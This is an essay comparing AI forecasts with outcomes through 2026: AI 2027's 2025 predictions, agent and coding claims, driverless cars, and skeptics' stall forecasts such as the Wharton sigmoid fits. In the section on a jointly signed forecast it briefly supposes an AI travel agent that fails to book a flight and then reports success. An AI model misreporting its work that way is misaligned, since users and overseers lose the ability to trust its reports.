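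| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, the best score was 72% when the group made its forecast. Models then gained 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, so the miss was larger than the final score suggests. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, judged the same prediction nearly right because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% at the end of September. It also listed Claude Opus 4.1 at 80% in August, while the group used 74.5%. The higher figures probably come from runs that used extra computing power.

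Another large miss was uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to research on better methods, which got a grade of 17%. By early 2026 the group had sharply lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025, so its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its old estimate for the start of the year. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the group explained that the low grade was mostly due to this revised starting point rather than slow growth.

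For time horizons, the group reported that models were at 104% of the pace of a typical simulation from April 2025 that matched the scenario, but only 66% of the pace on the graph it had originally published, which contained an error.

The forecasters also chose the measures, starting points and weights used to grade their predictions. They don't seem to have graded themselves generously, since they published their own error and preferred a method that gave a low overall figure. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, and counting all 15 equally would have raised the average to 75% and the median to 84%. Still, another grader could reasonably have reported anything from 58% to 84%.

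Self-grading is a bigger problem for predictions without numbers. The group called its description of 2025, in which "AIs function more like employees", fairly accurate, but it was thinking mainly of coding agents. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of freelance projects.

The scenario's predictions looked more accurate as 2026 went on. In August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace of progress at 70–90% of the scenario's. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion in September, compared with $38 billion for the leading company in the scenario. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, by November AI was speeding up progress as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

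Larger pretrained models seem to have contributed little to progress in 2025. The group's best guess, with wide uncertainty, is that no company that year did a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February. It also thinks that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 probably share one base model. If so, most of the gains came from further training and better agent software.

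### Agents as employees

The forecasts most relevant to open-ended work are about agents taking jobs alongside people. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting AGI by 2027. He expected companies to have something like a "drop-in remote worker" by then. It would join a company like a new hire, talk to colleagues on Slack, use the company's software and work alone on projects for weeks.

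Aschenbrenner's forecast also relied on more than size. He extended the trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, then added gains from what he called unhobbling, which meant removing obstacles such as a model's inability to use a computer, think for a long time or learn about the company using it.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) assessed eight of the essay's main predictions in mid-2026. Three were on track, two were open, two were too early to grade, and one, that openly available models would fade away, was clearly wrong. *How did Leo do* (2026) reviewed the essay in March, but its author left most of the analysis to Claude.

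As of December 2026, the forecast of a drop-in remote worker has 13 months left to come true. Agents can now use computers and think for hours, so developers have removed much of the first two obstacles. The third remains. No company sells an agent that learns a particular job the way a new employee does, although Sholto Douglas predicted that this would be solved in 2026. An employer also couldn't simply drop in a worker that fails at nearly three in five projects. The forecast could still come true for programming, but it looks unlikely for office work in general unless there is another jump in the next year like the one from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2.

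The heads of AI companies made shorter-term forecasts. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July, struggled to attract widespread use. Coding agents did much better. Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year by September, and programmers' output at the company studied by He and colleagues rose gradually from the middle of 2025. Altman was therefore partly right about programmers but wrong about most other workers.

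In March 2025 Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) interpreted this charitably, as a claim about Anthropic alone, and still concluded that it had not come true after seven months. *2025 in AI predictions* also marked it false, and added that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. AI has since come to write most of the code at the leading companies, but later than Amodei predicted.

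Even writing 90% of the code is much less than doing 90% of a programmer's job, which also includes deciding what to build and checking the result. Suppose programmers spend 30% of their time writing code and AI does 90% of that instantly. They save 27% of their time, so they can do about 1.4 times as much work.

Todd compared forecasts with what had happened by October 2026 and found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Advances they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. This rule is helpful for things that eventually happened, but we can't use it to estimate how long to wait for something that hasn't arrived, such as an AI that can do general office work.

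### Driverless cars

Driverless cars provide the longest test of these predictions, because companies promised them long before they promised office agents. In September 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. In October 2016 Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

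Neither of Musk's predictions came true on time. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 and to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Brin had predicted that public access would take five years, but it took eight in one suburban area and almost twelve in a major city.

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress in the physical world. In its entry for 2023, self-driving cars don't seem to be "happening anytime soon". Most people in the story think the current paradigm can't handle the complexity of the real world. A few "true believers" think it could if the networks were about a hundred times larger or the cars could crash a hundred thousand times while learning, but nobody can afford to test this. In his interview with Collier, Kokotajlo cited this prediction as evidence that he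 hadn't exaggerated physical-world progress. By November 2026, Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

Waymo made the problem easier in several ways, so it did not need a hundred thousand crashes. Its cars use detailed maps and carry lasers and radar as well as cameras. The company opened one area at a time, practiced rare events in simulation and kept staff available to offer suggestions when the driving software had low confidence in what to do. Over the years, its engineers also replaced many hand-written rules with neural networks, including transformers that predict how other people on the road will move.

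Whether this required a new idea depends on the starting date. When Brin made his promise in 2012, deep learning was only beginning to take over image recognition and the transformer was five years away, so the promise depended on discoveries that nobody had made yet. By 2019 both existed, and most of the remaining work was engineering, testing and gradual expansion, with no single discovery marking the point when the cars began to work.

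Waymo's safety record is now good. Fortune reports that the company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo did the analysis itself, but the difference is large and so is the number of miles.

Even so, on November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, though it kept operating on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

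Self-driving cars can have a low crash rate and still blunder at a road closure, because the crash rate is an average and most miles are ordinary. At a closure the usual rules stop applying, and the driver has to work out what the people in charge want. Most human drivers would understand a line of patrol cars without any practice. Such mistakes are more serious when cars share software, because if one car misreads a scene, others are likely to misread it the same way.

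The closure therefore gives some support to people who think today's systems generalise poorly. But it doesn't show that self-driving cars need a new idea to drive safely, because they already do so on most roads where Waymo operates. They rely on maps, limits on where they can go and human help, which general office agents would often lack.

### Skills and dependable work

| Forecast | Made | Due | Result by December 2026 | What changed besides scale |
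|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generators stop mixing up details | June 2022 | "A few months" | Two and a half to three years for short prompts | Better captions, image generation inside a language model |
| An image generator meets three of five prompts | June 2022 | June 2025 | Met | The same |
| AI assistants do serious work | August 2021 | 2026 | Met in programming, partly met elsewhere | Reasoning training, tools, practice environments |
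| *AI 2027*'s figures for 2025 | April 2025 | December 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace | Mostly further training of existing models |
| Agents join the workforce | January 2025 | December 2025 | Partly met in programming | Reasoning training, agent software |
| AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed | The same |
| Drop-in remote worker | June 2024 | End of 2027 | Open | Computer use and longer thinking, but not learning on the job |
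| The public can use driverless cars | September 2012 | 2017 | Three years late near Phoenix, seven in San Francisco | Deep learning, transformers, sensors, maps, human help |
| A million Tesla robotaxis | April 2019 | 2020 | Missed | – |

AI usually did gain the skills that people could name and test, though often later than optimists predicted. Doing work dependably has taken longer. Image generators learned to draw a fox wearing lipstick within three years, while the public waited eight years for a driverless taxi and is still waiting for an AI that can do general office work. These are famous forecasts, not a random sample, so they are weak evidence of how long such delays usually are.

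One forecaster reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her predictions for 2025 had been somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue. *AI 2027* also overestimated benchmark scores and underestimated revenue, though its error on revenue was small. Customers evidently pay for agents well before they can trust them to work unsupervised, so high revenue is weak evidence that the agents' work is reliable.

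None of the successes shows that scale alone was enough, because developers also changed their training methods, data or software in every case. But none required a replacement for deep learning, although driverless cars did need deep learning to be developed first.

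## Have predictions that progress would stall come true?

Skeptics have also made forecasts with specific dates. Many of their claims that AI could never do something, or would soon stop improving at it, have proved wrong, in one case within weeks. But people sometimes pick a bad example for a good argument, so each failure needs to be examined to see whether the argument behind it was wrong too.

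### A pushed table and a reported slowdown

In January 2022 Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that language models would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. He thought no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text wouldn't know it. Within about a year, OpenAI's models were answering correctly when asked what happens to the object.

This somewhat weakens his argument, because he chose the example to show what text leaves out, and the models apparently inferred it from what people do write. But his larger claim is about acting in the physical world, and clearing a table with a robot arm is much harder than describing a table that moves.

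In March 2022, Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which suggested that larger models might already be close to diminishing returns. That forecast was wrong. GPT-4 came out a year later and no longer made many of the errors he had collected. His argument for adding explicit symbols doesn't depend on when diminishing returns set in.

The slowdown reports of late 2024 had better evidence. The Information reported in November that OpenAI's next large model was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had leveled off. OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 the following February, and many users found it only slightly better.

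The reports were probably right about pretraining, but anyone who concluded that AI progress was ending was wrong, since o1 had already been out for two months. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to past results and checked how well each predicted later ones. On three of four measures, the best fit used two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Progress on the fourth measure did not speed up. That measure gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may have sped up less.

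### "A Bear Case"

In *A Bear Case* (2025), Thane Ruthenis made more checkable predictions than most skeptics. Ruthenis thinks AGI would probably kill everyone, but doesn't expect it to come from language models.

| Prediction, March 2025 | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 will improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 | Not a fair test, since GPT-5 was a reasoning model and probably not a larger GPT-4.5 |
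| Reasoning training "will not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification" | Unclear: freelance scores rose steeply, but agents did poor research |
| AI will probably beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2025 | Too optimistic: the best models still failed more than half of it |
| Much longer reasoning won't lead to AI solving mathematics | AI solved several famous problems, but others are still open |
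| Reports of AI making discoveries by itself will turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked | Wrong in mathematics |
| Known methods won't produce AGI | Open |

Ruthenis also underestimated agents. He wrote that language models were still as bad as GPT-3.5 at staying on target during long tasks, and that increasingly elaborate harnesses brought almost no improvement. METR's time horizon was 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models he was judging, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* credits much of the practical improvement between April and December 2025 to two harnesses, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

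The mathematical results are a bigger problem for his argument. Ruthenis thought models could do little more than solve problems whose solutions were in their training data, and close variations on those problems. The new construction in the Unique Games proof is hard to reconcile with that view. To his credit, he wrote in advance that if AI solved mathematics, it "might invalidate the rest of my predictions". AI has not solved all of mathematics, but it has done enough that his theory needs at least a large revision.

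His dates have held up better than his theory. He expected someone to find a different approach and guessed that AGI was 5 to 15 years away, sooner than many people with more faith in language models predict.

### The Wharton curves

In February 2026 a team that included researchers from the Wharton business school argued that METR's data did not show exponential growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted the time horizons with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out looking exponential and then levels off. A standard formula for such a curve is

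h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where h is the time horizon at time t, L is the ceiling, k sets the speed and m is the midpoint, when growth in hours is fastest. At the midpoint, h is exactly half of L. Their fitted curve had already passed its midpoint, which meant that it could never double again.

The paper's prediction failed almost at once. METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with its 12-hour horizon, to the chart on February 20, and in May it added Claude Mythos Preview, which had an even longer one. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) gave the paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". Some people who expected growth to continue also underestimated it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster who now works at METR wrote that her January 14 predictions about software already seemed much too conservative a month later.

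METR explains on its website why such fits are unstable. Long before the midpoint m, the formula is almost the same as the exponential L × e^(k(t − m)). Making the ceiling L ten times higher and the midpoint ln(10)/k later gives the same early curve. If horizons double every four months, early data therefore can't distinguish a ceiling of 20 hours from a ceiling of 200 hours with a midpoint about 13 months later.

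The Wharton team also measured the curve's errors in hours, while METR measures them on a logarithmic scale. In hours, even a large percentage error on a short horizon is tiny, so GPT-2's two-second horizon had almost no influence on the result. The newest models, whose horizons were the least certain, largely determined it. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less.

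### A second curve that is harder to refute

The paper also contains a more careful forecast, which the results from February did not refute. It models an AI's ability as the base model's ability multiplied by the ability that reasoning training adds, with each following its own S-curve. The fitted midpoints were November 21, 2024, for the base model and June 6, 2026, for reasoning. The earlier date fits the reports that pretraining gains were slowing.

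Because the parts are multiplied, their ceilings limit further progress. If the base model has reached 90% of its ceiling and reasoning has reached 50%, ability can rise only by a factor of 1/(0.9 × 0.5), or about 2.2, until somebody adds a third part. Ge and colleagues write that "unless significant breakthroughs happen, progress will plateau". They assumed this rather than deriving it from the data, and they left it to others to judge whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming.

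This forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, and then flattens. METR's chart ended in May with Claude Mythos (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*), so it cannot show which forecast was right. Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks shows no slowdown before July. It rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, a pace of about 15 points a year, compared with about 10.5 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and December 2025.

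After July, the best score on freelance projects rose from 15.8% to 41.3% in four months, and METR estimated in October that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The team fitted a different measure, but a general plateau that began in the summer should have shown up in at least one of these two.

The team acknowledged that its models had more adjustable numbers than METR's and that it had tested them only on the data used to fit them. It presented the plateau as a plausible alternative, to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were. The version for ICML, a machine learning conference, has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but in it the team still says that its goal is not a rigorous forecast. The team also calls for better ways to evaluate forecasts. Epoch AI's test on later data is the kind of check the team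 wanted, though none of the eight curves Epoch tested was a sigmoid.

Measuring progress in hours of time horizon is also a problem for both sides. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that a claim that progress is exponential or hitting a wall needs a scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does on a thermometer. If each extra hour of time horizon meant the same improvement, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress combined.

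Equal multiples of the time horizon don't mean equal improvements in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, but improvement in ability could speed up or slow down while time horizons keep growing at the same exponential rate.

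### Dating the end of a trend

Alexander accepts that no growth lasts forever. Epidemics stop when they run out of people to infect, and the airspeed record has stood at about 3,500 km/h for decades. But Alexander objects to treating this as a reason to think that AI progress is about to stop. The United Nations has repeatedly and wrongly forecast that falling birth rates would level off in some countries, and official forecasters predicted a slowdown in solar power year after year while installations kept growing.

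Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can estimate when cases will peak. AI forecasters understand some of the causes of progress, such as the cost of data centers, but nobody knows exactly why scaling laws work or whether they will stop working. Alexander says skeptics should either offer a model of these causes or fall back on Lindy's law. If the trend began in 2019 and has lasted seven years, its chance of ending within the next two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%, under that law.

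The answer depends heavily on the starting date. If the present trend began with o1 in September 2024, it had lasted 20 months when Alexander wrote in May 2026. The chance of its ending within 24 more months is then 24/(20 + 24), or about 55%.

One of Alexander's readers objected that most people hear about a trend only once it has become large, which tends to be late in its life. If the chance of noticing a trend rises in proportion to its age, the probability that a seven-year trend will end within two years becomes 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%. This objection applies less to researchers who were already following language models in 2019.

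Alexander's examples also have a selection problem. People remember and joke about forecasters who predicted a peak too early, but correct predictions get much less attention. His list is good evidence that such mistakes are common, but we can't use it to estimate how often predictions of a peak are wrong.

Other readers focused on the airspeed record, which Alexander describes as three or four generations of technology. Propeller planes reached their limit, jets replaced them, and each new design started another S-curve. AI's exponential might also consist of several S-curves, such as one from pretraining larger models followed by one from reasoning training. In that case, a smooth trend would show that researchers had found each new method before the previous one reached its limit, but not that the latest method is enough.

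Ideas can also run out. One reader gave the example of nails, which once made up about half a percent of the American economy. A series of inventions cut their price by more than 90%, but nobody has made them much cheaper since the mid-twentieth century.

One answer is that users see only the overall curve of progress, so the number of ideas behind it matters little to them. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to know when AI will reach a given level of ability. But anyone who gives this answer is assuming that new ideas will keep arriving, and so agrees with those who say AI needs them.

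Progress could also slow for reasons other than a lack of new ideas. Nvidia's quarterly data center revenue grew 15-fold in three years, and few people expect it to do so again in the next three. A commenter on *A Bear Case* expected a slowdown around 2028 to 2034, because scaling faster takes exponentially more money. *METR Time Horizons* expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and companies can no longer increase it so quickly. Both forecasts are more useful than a curve fitted to the results alone, because they name a cause that other people can check. But if progress slowed because companies ran out of money, that would not show that the current approach lacks anything.

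### A forecast that both sides signed

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, November 2025) is a joint forecast by people who disagreed strongly about the future of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland expected AI to transform the world within ten years, while Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expected slower change, like that brought by electricity. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, several people from the two camps looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

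They agreed that AI might match or beat human experts by 2027 or 2028 on every benchmark in the launch reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and on the ARC-AGI tests. They also agreed it might still be unreliable at everyday jobs. They said "none of us would be that surprised" if AI couldn't dependably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website by the end of 2029. This is weaker than predicting that AI will fail, so a reliable booking agent in 2028 would not prove them wrong.

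Their reason was the long tail of rare errors. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but would hardly ever send a client to London by mistake. The joint statement says an AI might get lost on the website, fail to book anything and then report that it had succeeded. An AI agent that books 99.9% of flights correctly would still get 1,000 in every million wrong. The *AI 2027* team thought such flaws might be gone within five years and probably would be within ten, while Kapoor and Narayanan expected them to last much longer.

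The part of the prediction about benchmarks is coming true early, at least for ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September 2026 when it could keep its earlier reasoning. The part about everyday failures also looks right so far, judging by the freelance projects, but it covers another three years.

They also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science", but this prediction is in more doubt. The proofs of autumn 2026 come close to refuting it more than two years early, if mathematics counts as science. However, the failure of the CRUX agents suggests that the prediction could still hold if independent discovery means choosing a good question and testing it in the world.

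The signatories also agreed that AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, Kokotajlo and his fellow forecasters put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at 35–65%. It should now be easier to find a testable prediction on which the two camps disagree.

### How to make "a breakthrough is needed" testable

The claim that AI can't do a certain job without a breakthrough is impossible to disprove if skeptics can decide afterward what counts as one. If AI keeps failing, they seem to be right, and if it succeeds, they can call the most important change developers made the breakthrough. The Wharton team's forecast has this weakness, because continued progress could always mean that a "significant breakthrough" had happened. Believers in scaling can do the reverse and call the same change scaling, as in the dispute over whether o1 counted.

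Skeptics who predict a stall should say in advance which changes would count as a breakthrough. For example, a skeptic could count a network that changes its own weights in use, or one that isn't a transformer, but not more reasoning training, longer context windows, better harnesses or better notes. Developers don't always publish these details, so the skeptic should also name a judge, as Alexander did for his bet on image generators.

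A task that tests a prediction of stalled progress has to be hard enough to be interesting but easier than AGI itself. When a reader asked Ruthenis what would change his mind, another complained that his answers amounted to waiting until language models were already AGI. A third defended Ruthenis on the grounds that AI has often done things people thought would require general intelligence, such as playing chess. But a skeptic who accepts only the hardest tests may get no warning before AGI arrives.

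Predictions also need a clear date and measure. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt expects low-quality AI comments to become "noticeably more of a problem", but admits that they are too hard to count for a numerical prediction. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* has an exact date, but it could come true because investors lost interest or engineering took longer than expected, so we still wouldn't know whether AI needed a new idea.

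A better prediction might be that, by the end of 2028, no transformer with fixed weights will complete 80% of a new set of freelance projects that its developers have never seen. A transformer that did so would prove the skeptic wrong, even if it was trained with a new reward. If none did, but a network that learned during the job reached 80% with a similar budget, that would be strong evidence that fixed-weight transformers lacked something the projects required.
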